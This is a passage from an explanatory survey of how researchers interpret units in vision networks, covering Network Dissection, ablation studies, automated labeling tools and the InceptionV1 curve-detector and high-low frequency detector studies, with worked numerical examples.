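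A synthetic image shows something that can excite the unit, but experiments with people give less favorable evidence about what viewers learn from it. In a 2021 experiment, the group that saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. This was a direct test of using the two together, but a limited one, because participants spent less than ten seconds on a typical trial and couldn't test their ideas on the network. A researcher can form a hypothesis from a synthetic image and then test it, as Carter and colleagues did when they pasted a baseball onto a picture of a whale.

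Comparing synthetic images with the photographs that most activate a feature is also a good defense against tampering, and Bareeva and colleagues recommend it. After the attack on the weapon detector, none of the 100 photographs that most activated the rifle feature showed a penguin, so an inspector who looked at them would have noticed the mismatch. The comparison also helps when the photographs are manipulated instead, since the synthetic images in the experiment by Nanfack and colleagues still showed what the channels had detected before. None of the three groups manipulated both kinds of image at once, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that an attacker might.

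The attacks matter most to people, such as regulators, who have to judge a network built by a stranger. They are not evidence that the images of InceptionV1's face or curve detectors are wrong, because nobody altered that network to hide anything. The comparison of activations and the experiments with people are more relevant to ordinary networks. They justify Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use synthetic images to find hypotheses and other methods to confirm them, which is close to what the method's developers had recommended.

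Interpreting photographs requires the same caution. Zhou and colleagues point out that choosing every image with an activation above some cutoff tends to yield many that barely exceed it, so a slightly different cutoff can change the selection and what the feature appears to mean. In a simulation, a small increase in the target activation changed such a selection 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as it changed the samples drawn by their own method.

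## Counting interpretable units and removing them

Face and text detectors might be rare exceptions among thousands of units that people can't interpret. To learn how common such detectors are, researchers have to label every unit in a layer and count the interpretable ones.

### Object detectors in a network that names places

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, paid crowd workers to do the labeling. They compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the other trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of places, such as bedrooms and bookstores. The training labels for these photographs named only the place.

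For each unit, the workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, with the responsible regions marked. They named the common theme, picked out the images that didn't fit it and classified the theme on a scale from simple colors to whole scenes. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fit more than 75% of their images.

In the last convolutional layer of the places network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people, and six each detected a different type of lamp. Although the places network was trained without object labels, it had more object detectors than the ImageNet network.

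The objects these units detected were mostly ones that help tell places apart. In a separate set of labeled photographs, Zhou and colleagues counted how often each object appeared and for how many kinds of places it was the most informative. The number of units detecting an object correlated more strongly with the second count (0.84) than with the first (0.54). This fits Yosinski and colleagues' explanation of their face detector.

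### Scoring units against labeled pixels

Crowd workers are too slow for networks with many thousands of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The program scores a unit in four steps:

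1. It runs all the images through the network and records the unit's activation at every position.
2. It finds the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, it compares the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry the concept's label.

The score is the intersection over union, summed over the images:

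IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Suppose there are only three photographs and the concept is "lamp".

| Photograph | Pixels the unit marks | Pixels labeled "lamp" | Pixels in both | Pixels in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 6 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Office | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Beach | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 6 | 20 |

The unit's score for "lamp" is 6/20, or 0.30. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. They label each detector with its highest-scoring concept, so a polysemantic neuron gets only one label.

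The cutoff is strict for concepts that cover much of the image, because a unit marks just 0.5% of all positions. Even if those positions always fell inside a concept covering 10% of the pixels, the unit would score only 0.05. When a concept covers as many pixels as the unit marks, only about 8% of them have to coincide. Different cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

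To check the labels, the researchers asked people whether each one described most of a unit's top image patches. The table gives the results for AlexNet trained on places. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, provides the breakdown by type. The last two columns cover only the units that people could interpret.

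| Layer | Units people could interpret | Color detectors | Object detectors | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The shift from colors to objects matches what Zeiler and Fergus saw in their projections. The automatic labels are rough, since people rejected 29% of them even in the best layer.

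The researchers compared networks by counting the distinct concepts that units in the last convolutional layer matched. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. This ranking depends partly on how many units the layer has, and VGG has the most concepts per unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reported that the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on places matched 51 kinds of objects, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colors.

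The training task mattered too. Networks trained on places matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to color gray photographs had almost no color detectors, presumably because its input contained no color.

Units can also change what they detect. In one network trained on places, one unit switched from detecting roads to detecting cars, and another switched from roads to airplanes. When the researchers retrained an ImageNet network on places, a unit that had detected white dogs began to detect waterfalls.

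### Are single units special?

Counting interpretable units makes sense only if single units are more likely to have a meaning than arbitrary combinations of units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had concluded that they are not. They assigned a random weight to every unit in a layer, forming what is called a direction, and searched for the real images with the highest weighted sum of activations. In AlexNet and a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a single unit.

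Bau and colleagues tested this claim in 2017 by rotating the axes of a layer, which replaces all its units with mixtures of them. Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, and a photograph of a dog gives the activations (4, 0) while a photograph of a car gives (0, 4). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new units are (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The first new unit gives 2.8 for both photographs, so it doesn't distinguish the dog from the car. The layer has lost no information, because the next layer could undo the rotation.

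In the fifth layer of AlexNet, a random rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts the units matched by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. If meaning were spread evenly over all directions, rotation would have changed which concepts the units matched but not how many. The rotation barely affected classification accuracy, which reached 51.7% after the researchers retrained the layers above, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

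Szegedy and colleagues judged a few top images by eye and reported no count, while Zhou and colleagues scored each direction over a whole dataset in their rotation test. They found one rotated direction whose top images consistently showed heads, but its score over the dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. A weighted sum is highest for images that strongly excite several heavily weighted units, so its top images may look alike even if the images that produce weaker activations have little in common. Extreme images were also a poor guide in the experiments with people.

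The rotation test is better evidence because it counts interpretable units, but it can count only those that match a concept labeled in Broden. A rotated direction might track something Broden doesn't label.

### What removing a unit damages

A network might make little use of a unit that matches a concept. Ablation tests this by holding the unit's activation at zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units most closely tied to one class are also the most important. They measured this tie with a selectivity index:

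selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for one class and 2 for the rest scores 0.5, and a unit that fires for only one class scores 1.

A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage its removal did. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In networks for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mainly from the early layers. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying such units, or synthesizing images for them, might be misleading.

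Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that the result of removing a unit depends on how one measures damage. When they removed a bed detector from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

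They confirmed that selective units matter less for overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. With 365 classes, the worst-affected one would usually lose some accuracy by chance, so they also removed random directions from the layer for comparison. This reduced accuracy on individual classes less, which is further evidence that single units are special.

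The index also measures a unit's selectivity for classes rather than features. Suppose a perfect grass detector averages 5 for the half of the classes whose photographs all show grass and 0 for the rest. Its average over all classes but the highest-scoring one is about 2.5, so it scores only 0.33 and looks unselective. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features. Many of the unexpected detectors, such as those for faces and text, respond to features that several classes share.

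Bau and colleagues extended these experiments in 2020 with the VGG-16 trained on places. They tested how well it could distinguish ski resorts from all other places, where guessing is right 50% of the time. They used the training photographs to rank the units for removal and other photographs to measure the resulting drop in accuracy, so the drop isn't an artifact of how they chose the units.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
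|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern was similar for the other classes. Accuracy fell to 53.0% on average when the researchers removed the 20 most important units for each class. The units that matched concepts best were important to many classes, which helps explain why an index based on single classes did not reflect their importance.

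Ablation shows which units a trained network uses, but another network might not need units like them. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that discouraged class selectivity during training. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and reducing it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. On another set of small photographs, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Class-selective units therefore aren't necessary for good performance, even though networks that have them may depend on them for particular classes.

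### Switching trees off and doors on

In an image generator, a unit's effect is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues used a generative adversarial network that had learned without labels to turn random numbers into realistic pictures of churches. They scored each unit by comparing its activation maps with the objects in the finished pictures.

Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. When the researchers set 20 door units to high activations at a chosen spot, a door appeared there, in a size and style that suited the building. The same change had almost no effect in the sky or on a tree.

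These experiments show that the units help produce the objects, which a match between activations and pixels could not establish. The units are not the only cause, since nearly half of the tree pixels remained. In a second generator, trained on kitchens, large windows often appeared even when the unit that best matched windows was inactive.

### Programs that write the labels

Network Dissection can find only concepts on its list, which is a serious limitation in a search for unexpected features. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that describes units in free text. Its training data came from people who described what the top image regions had in common for about 20,000 units in seven networks. For a unit with top regions E, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

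log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The first term favors descriptions that people would probably give for these regions, and the second penalizes descriptions that they would give for many units. Suppose "grass" has a probability of 0.2 for the regions and 0.1 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "grass" scores −1.15 and "grass near animals" scores −0.92, so the program chooses the more specific description.

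For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN's descriptions agreed with human ones better than Network Dissection's labels did, scoring 0.38 compared with 0.24 on a standard measure of text similarity. MILAN also found units sensitive to faces in networks trained on photographs with blurred faces. But it sometimes made plain mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

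Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units without using human descriptions. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a collection, then labels a unit with the word whose scores best match the unit's activations across the images. It labeled all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. In an evaluation of 500 random units, the labels were a good match for 65.5% on average. Any mistakes CLIP makes about the images can lead to wrong labels.

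MAIA, an agent built on a language model that can also process images, is not limited to a fixed collection of them. It writes and runs small experiments in which it can view the images that most activate a unit, generate or edit images, and measure the unit's response. For example, it can remove the dog from a picture of a lawn and see whether the activation falls. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label features and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can also reuse results from earlier experiments.

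### Testing a label on new images

Ji, Hu and colleagues made such a test a routine step in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026). Their method, SIEVE, first discards units whose strongest activations don't stand out from their typical ones. For each remaining unit, it groups the image patches that activate the unit most strongly by similarity and uses CLIP to propose labels for each group. An image generator then makes new pictures from each label. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original photographs do.

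The images that most activated one unit in a ResNet-18 seemed to fit both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The unit's activation rate was 98% for pictures of curly coats and 26% for pictures of beards.

In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect's and 46% for MILAN's. Part of this lead arises because SIEVE drops labels that score below the initial average and then recalculates the average. Without the verification step, the rate was 73%. The comparison also favors SIEVE because it leaves out units with no distinctive response.

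A high activation rate shows that pictures made from the label excite the unit, but other things might excite it just as much. The label may also misidentify what excites the unit, since a generated picture of a curly coat will usually show a whole dog. Ji and colleagues also removed a ResNet-50 unit that responded mainly to cats' eyes, which reduced accuracy mostly for cats and their relatives.

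## Seven tests of the curve detectors

Programs that label thousands of units can check each label only briefly, and some labels are subtly wrong. In InceptionV1's module mixed3b, Network Dissection's best match for unit 372 is "cat", but the unit appears to detect whiskers that point left. The method also gives object labels to many units that look like curve or boundary detectors, although a layer this early is unlikely to recognize objects. A team at OpenAI led by Chris Olah instead spent months on ten neurons in the same module, using seven kinds of evidence to test whether they detect curves.

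### Three claims and a place to test them

Olah and colleagues set out the reasons for this work in *Zoom In*, which makes three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. Each corresponds to a direction in a layer, which in the simplest case is a single neuron.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can work out what a circuit computes.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The team calls this universality.

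"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" described its claims as speculative and compared them to three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

Many researchers doubted even the first claim. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah recalls a longtime colleague saying that all interpretability research was obviously "bullshit". According to Olah and colleagues, people also struggled to state their views precisely, because the field had no clear terms to distinguish an object detector from a detector for a texture that usually accompanies the object. The team wanted an example that would either persuade skeptics or make them identify a specific flaw.

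Nearly everyone agrees that the first layer of an image network detects edges, but many people doubt that later layers detect ears or cars. Curves were a good choice because they fall between these cases. They are also easy to draw, which allows controlled experiments, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace the connections back to the input. Detecting curves isn't trivial, though. Programmers have long tried to write software that finds them in all kinds of photographs, and arguably still haven't succeeded.

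ImageNet has no label for curves, and InceptionV1 was never explicitly trained to detect them. Each of the ten neurons responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and responds most strongly to curves facing a particular direction, called the neuron's orientation. The neurons fire at only about 10% of positions, and they respond somewhat more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in color. The team didn't count units that use curves to detect something else, such as circles or spirals.

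Saying that a neuron "detects curves" can mean several things, and the team distinguished four. Causality means the curve itself excites the neuron, rather than something that tends to appear with curves. Generality means many kinds of curves excite it, and purity means the neuron has no other significant function. The fourth claim is that the ten neurons form a family that covers all orientations.

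### What excites neuron 3b:379

Activation maximization produced curves for these neurons every time, even with a diversity term that rewarded differences between the images. The same term had produced cats, foxes and cars for the polysemantic neuron 4e:55. The optimization added curves only because they raised the activation, which is evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire. But a curve detector might also respond weakly to something unrelated, and these images wouldn't reveal it.

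The team therefore examined how one of the neurons, 3b:379, responds to photographs over its whole range. They included the values that enter the rectifier, which show how close the neuron is to firing. These values average about −200 and are positive in 11% of cases. Above zero, stronger responses become exponentially rarer. The team sampled photographs at random from different levels:

| Value entering the rectifier | Typical photographs |
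|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the synthetic image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs, and some curves turned by about 45 degrees |
| Strongly negative | Curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

The photographs that excite the neuron less therefore still tend to show curves, but worse ones. Examining only the strongest examples could not have established this.

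Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 show clocks, so it might seem to be a clock detector. To find out what the neuron responded to in each photograph, the team used the formula for the value entering its rectifier:

z = b + Σ_j w_j h_j

Here h_j is the activation of neuron j in the previous module, mixed3a, w_j is the weight that connects it to 3b:379, and b is a constant. Each product w_j h_j is one earlier neuron's contribution. The researchers synthesized images that excited the earlier neurons in proportion to their contributions, and the images showed curves. The contributions are approximate because the formula leaves out a rectifier inside the module.

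Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, then took more than 800 photographs, with equal numbers from each range of activation, and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. He used four groups: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image and opposing curve (one turned by more than 45 degrees). The groups separated cleanly by activation, but the neuron still fired for many photographs he had labeled unrelated.

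When the team synthesized images of the earlier neurons' contributions for these photographs, many showed faint curves, so the team concluded that the neuron sometimes detects curves that people miss. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. But the synthesized images are weaker evidence here than they were for the clocks, because some of the strongest contributions come from earlier curve detectors. A curve would appear in the image even if those detectors had fired by mistake.

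The labels also leave doubt about recall, the share of all curves that make the neuron fire. After the team adjusted for how common each activation level is, most of the photographs labeled as curves came from levels at which the neuron fired weakly or not at all. A low rate of labeling errors could produce the same result. Suppose the neuron fires strongly at 1,000 positions, 900 of which show curves, and stays silent at 890,000. If the labeler mistakenly sees a curve at 1% of the silent positions, that adds 8,900 false curves, and the neuron seems to miss more than 90% of all curves. The team therefore published no figure for recall.

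Instead, they measured how much each group contributes to the neuron's average output, or expected activation, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by its probability. This measure accounts for how strong responses are as well as how often they occur. If a neuron outputs 10 at 100 positions and 600 at two others, the two strong responses contribute 1,200 and the hundred weak ones only 1,000. Curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379. The team thinks the rest comes from labeling errors and from noisy images that make the neuron misfire. This is plausible, but one of the researchers did all the labeling, and only for one of the ten neurons.

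### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Clear curves are rare in photographs, and no label gives their radius or orientation. The team therefore drew curves and varied both properties systematically, as neuroscientists do when studying living neurons. Simple drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. The drawings that activated it most had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in its synthetic image. Changing the colors or filling in the shapes made little difference, which supports the claim that the detector is general.

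Tighter curves excited the neuron over a wider range of orientations. This makes sense because a tighter curve contains more orientations, ranging from none in a straight line to all of them in a full circle.

The neuron also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, so it might respond to any shape that runs in roughly the right direction, round or not. To test this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. An angle excited the neuron when one of its lines ran along the tangent of the preferred curve, and most strongly when both lines together approximated the curve. The team then rounded off the corner in stages, and the highest response rose at each stage, so roundness contributes to the response beyond what the straight lines can explain.

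The same experiments revealed the most serious fault in these detectors. Although a curve detector can tolerate a different color or a much larger radius, barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change its activation by several standard deviations. The team varied only those two properties and expects that changes to individual pixels could have larger effects. Other groups of neurons are fragile in the same way, some as early as the second layer.

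To test whether the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, the team used tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. They rotated photographs that excited one neuron and recorded the whole family's responses. Each neuron's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, the next neuron began to fire.

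Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this relationship with the equation

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is an image, f(x) is the list of the detectors' activations and g is a rotation. On the left, g rotates the image, and on the right it moves the activations along the list. Suppose there are only four detectors, a quarter turn apart, and a photograph gives the activations 9, 1, 0 and 1. After a quarter turn, the same photograph should give 1, 9, 1 and 0.

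Because the ten neurons are not evenly spaced, the equation holds only approximately for them, and by themselves they only roughly cover every orientation. The team plotted their tuning curves around a circle and found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill these gaps, and Gorton (2024) later found additional curve features that don't correspond to single neurons.

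### Reading the weights

The first four tests examine only the neuron's inputs and outputs, so they can't rule out a rare second response. The other three examine the neuron's connections, where a second function should be visible.

InceptionV1 builds curve detectors in stages. The first layer has edge filters that often come in pairs, one for a change from light to dark and the other for the reverse. The second layer combines such pairs into edge detectors that respond regardless of which side is darker. The third layer detects lines and tiny curves, and mixed3a detects longer lines and larger curves. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b mostly combine the line and curve detectors of mixed3a.

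In a convolutional network, the weights between two channels form a small grid, here 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues looked at the grid that connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The large positive weights formed a curve, surrounded by weights that were slightly negative or near zero. The later neuron therefore responds when the earlier detector fires at each point along an arc, detecting small curves tangent to it. The team calls these "tangent curves". If the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

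The early detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, and the team calls these responses echoes. The ten neurons in mixed3b have no echoes, probably because of the negative weights. Suppose a later neuron combines two early detectors at three points, with a weight of 2 for the detector that matches its orientation and −2 for the opposing one. Each early detector outputs 3 for a curve in its own orientation and 1 for an opposing curve.

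| Curve in the image | Matching detector | Opposing detector | Later neuron with positive weights only | Later neuron with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred orientation | 3 at each point | 1 at each point | 18 | 18 − 6 = 12 |
| Opposite orientation | 1 at each point | 3 at each point | 6 | 6 − 18 = −12, which the rectifier turns into 0 |

With positive weights alone, the echo would reach the later neuron as an activation of 6. Inhibition from the opposing detector removes it.

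The pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation of the curve that a neuron detects. A detector for curves turned by 90 degrees has nearly the same grids, also turned by 90 degrees and connected to different early detectors. Nobody designed this symmetry, but it makes the circuit much easier to study, because anyone who understands one of the ten detectors largely understands the others.

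Olah and colleagues found nothing in the weights that suggested the neurons fire for anything other than curves, but they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. Each of these matters little, but together they could still produce a rare response to something else, so the weights are evidence, but not proof, that the neurons respond only to curves.

The connections to the next module, mixed4a, show that the curve detectors contribute to detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. A circle detector receives positive weights from curve detectors of every orientation, arranged around a center. The network also builds small circle detectors from small curve detectors in an earlier layer, with much the same pattern of weights.

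In mixed4a, it becomes harder to say what counts as a curve detector. Unit 406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. Its dataset examples showed the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The team decided the unit was better described as detecting a tilted circle in three dimensions, and they cite it as an example of how subjective such descriptions can be.

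### A replacement built by hand

For the last test, the researchers tried to build curve detectors themselves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose weights they set by hand, with no training, to carry out the algorithm they had found. The person who chose the weights did so without consulting those in InceptionV1. If the team had misunderstood an important step, the hand-built neurons should have behaved differently from the originals.

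On drawn curves, the hand-built neurons responded roughly as InceptionV1's own curve detectors did over a range of radii and orientations. They were less tolerant of changes in color and texture, which InceptionV1's detectors largely ignore. The hand-built version therefore captures how the circuit detects shape but lacks some of what the circuit needs to work on ordinary photographs.

This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the main algorithm, because a vague or mistaken description wouldn't produce working weights. It doesn't prove that they found everything in the original circuit, since two circuits can respond similarly to drawn curves but differently to other images.

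The circuit has about 50,000 weights, less than 1% of InceptionV1's 6.8 million. In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that this was probably the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood. Language models at the time already had hundreds of billions of weights. He called this difference in scale the main drawback of studying circuits, but hoped that symmetries and other recurring patterns would make large networks easier to study than their size suggests.

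The team expected the study of curve detectors to take a week, but it took months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and they spent much of that time checking and refining their first idea. They believe that synthetic images and dataset examples usually reveal a neuron's main function quickly. Even if they are right, researchers need slower tests to find out which first impressions are wrong, as with the apparent curve detector in mixed4a.

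One oddity remained unexplained after all this work. The neurons respond slightly more strongly to a curve that has short lines perpendicular to it, like the teeth of a comb, and the team calls this "combing". They suggest several possible reasons:

- Many curves in photographs have such lines, including wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim.
- The later layers may use curve detectors to help detect fur.
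- Perpendicular lines may increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings.
- Combing may be a side effect of the way the network distinguishes a single curve from a repeating texture.

Combing also occurs in line detectors and in networks trained on photographs of places. A detector that responds to spokes isn't purely a curve detector, but the spokes affect it only weakly, and much less than the curve does.

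### Fifteen neurons nobody had predicted

Someone who expects curves might see them in ambiguous evidence. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth shading on the other, are a useful check on this bias because the researchers had no existing description to impose on them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen such neurons in mixed3a.

The team tested them much as it had tested the curve detectors. Synthetic images always showed this contrast, even with the diversity term. Many dataset examples showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed no boundary between objects. The neurons also fired for the text of a watermark and for the brushed metal of a music player next to its smooth screen. The neurons therefore respond to the change in detail itself,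 and an object's edge is only one common cause of such a change.

The team then generated patterns with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other, and varied the orientation and how much the two sides differed in fineness. Each of the fifteen neurons preferred a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full 360 degrees.

The weights explained how the detectors work. The strongest inputs to any one detector came from two groups of neurons in the layer below, one that responds to fine textures and another that responds to coarse ones. The same two groups fed all the detectors. To check that the groups were real, the researchers approximated the weight from each earlier channel c at each position p as a sum of two products:

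W(c, p) ≈ u_c · S(p) + v_c · T(p)

The nonnegative numbers u_c and v_c indicate how strongly channel c belongs to each group. The maps S and T show where each group excites or inhibits the detector. The program that finds these numbers receives no information about fine or coarse textures, but one group turned out to respond to high frequencies and the other to low ones, both largely regardless of orientation. The two maps were nearly mirror images, with each group exciting the detector where the other inhibited it.

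For a detector that prefers fine detail on the left, the calculation is roughly

a = max(0, (H_left − L_left) + (L_right − H_right))

H is the response of the high-frequency group and L that of the low-frequency group. Suppose fine texture gives H = 4 and L = 1, while smooth shading gives H = 1 and L = 4. With fine texture on the left and smooth shading on the right, the activation is (4 − 1) + (4 − 1) = 6. If the sides are swapped, the sum is −6 and the neuron doesn't fire. If both sides are alike, the sum is 0, so fine texture alone isn't enough to activate the neuron.

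This account is simplified. One of the inputs, unit 181 in the layer below, already detects contrasts between textures and doesn't fit neatly into either group. InceptionV1 also reduces the number of channels between these layers, which might make the two groups look more distinct. But the researchers also found two such groups in networks without this bottleneck.

In mixed3b, the detectors mainly help find object boundaries. Eight of the 20 neurons there with the strongest connections to them detect some kind of boundary. These boundary detectors usually respond regardless of which side has the finer detail, and they combine the change in detail with other clues, such as edges and differences in color. Through negative weights, a neuron that detects an object can also use the absence of a boundary as a sign that the object continues.

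### Do the same detectors form elsewhere?

The third claim in *Zoom In*, universality, had the least evidence. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet as well as InceptionV1, and in networks trained on places. They said they had found curve detectors in every serious vision model they had examined carefully, but they called the evidence anecdotal because they hadn't compared the networks systematically. They also warned that neurons in two networks can respond to many of the same images while detecting different things, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies often would.

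The evidence for high-low frequency detectors goes further, because the team also compared how different networks build them. They found the neurons in AlexNet, Inception v4 and a 50-layer ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. AlexNet, the ResNet and Inception v3 build them from a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group, as InceptionV1 does. Two units are more likely to detect the same thing if they also have similar inputs, arranged in the same way. But the sample of networks is small, and most were trained on the same photographs.

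In their work on equivariance, Olah and colleagues predicted that if curve detectors really are rotated copies of one feature, a network forced to have rotated copies of neurons should also learn them. They trained a new network on ImageNet in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation, without specifying what any neuron should detect. The network learned curve detectors, along with detectors for boundaries and for fur that parts in a particular direction. The researchers consider this a successful prediction and a safeguard against fooling themselves. The network was very inaccurate at naming images, since they had made no effort to tune it. Its design was loosely based on InceptionV1, so the result is weaker evidence about very different networks.

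Later studies provide some of the missing evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said that many of the same early features occur in CLIP, although it was trained differently. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, a paper from outside his team, reports that many units in an image classifier respond selectively to the curvature of boundaries, much like some neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys.

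Vision transformers are a harder test, because they divide an image into patches instead of sliding convolutional filters over it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined 6,600 features in three such networks, using sparse autoencoders to separate the features. In the second layer of one network, the researchers found several curve detectors and repeated the tuning-curve experiment on them. Each responded consistently to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. These detectors are combinations of neurons, so the result supports the universality of curve features but not of single curve neurons. People rated the autoencoders' features as much easier to interpret than the networks' individual neurons.

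This study also found a difference from convolutional networks. A feature in the transformer's first layer detected an L-shaped corner when it lay within a single patch but not when it was split between patches. Early detectors in convolutional networks are much less sensitive to position. The two kinds of network can therefore learn similar features that fail in different circumstances.

Researchers have also reconsidered what the ten neurons in InceptionV1 represent. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, whose authors include Cammarata, argue that all the curve neurons read from one continuous curve feature. An orientation θ can be stored as a point on a circle, with the two coordinates cos θ and sin θ. A neuron that prefers the orientation θ_i can then compute

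cos(θ − θ_i) = cos θ · cos θ_i + sin θ · sin θ_i

This is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, so any number of neurons could use the same pair to respond to different orientations. The real structure also has components that vary faster as the curve rotates, which could account for responses to a narrower range of orientations than a simple cosine gives.

This interpretation is compatible with the seven tests, since each neuron would still respond to curves in its preferred orientation. But it conflicts with the idea in *Zoom In* that a feature corresponds to a single direction. If Fel and colleagues are right, InceptionV1 has one curve feature that spans several dimensions, and each of the ten neurons measures it in a different way.

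## Concept neurons in CLIP

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors respond to visual patterns. In 2021, a team at OpenAI that included Olah and Cammarata reported neurons in CLIP that respond to a subject, such as a person, a country or an emotion, whether it appears in a photograph, a drawing or printed words. CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels, which probably explains much of the difference.

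### Matching images with captions

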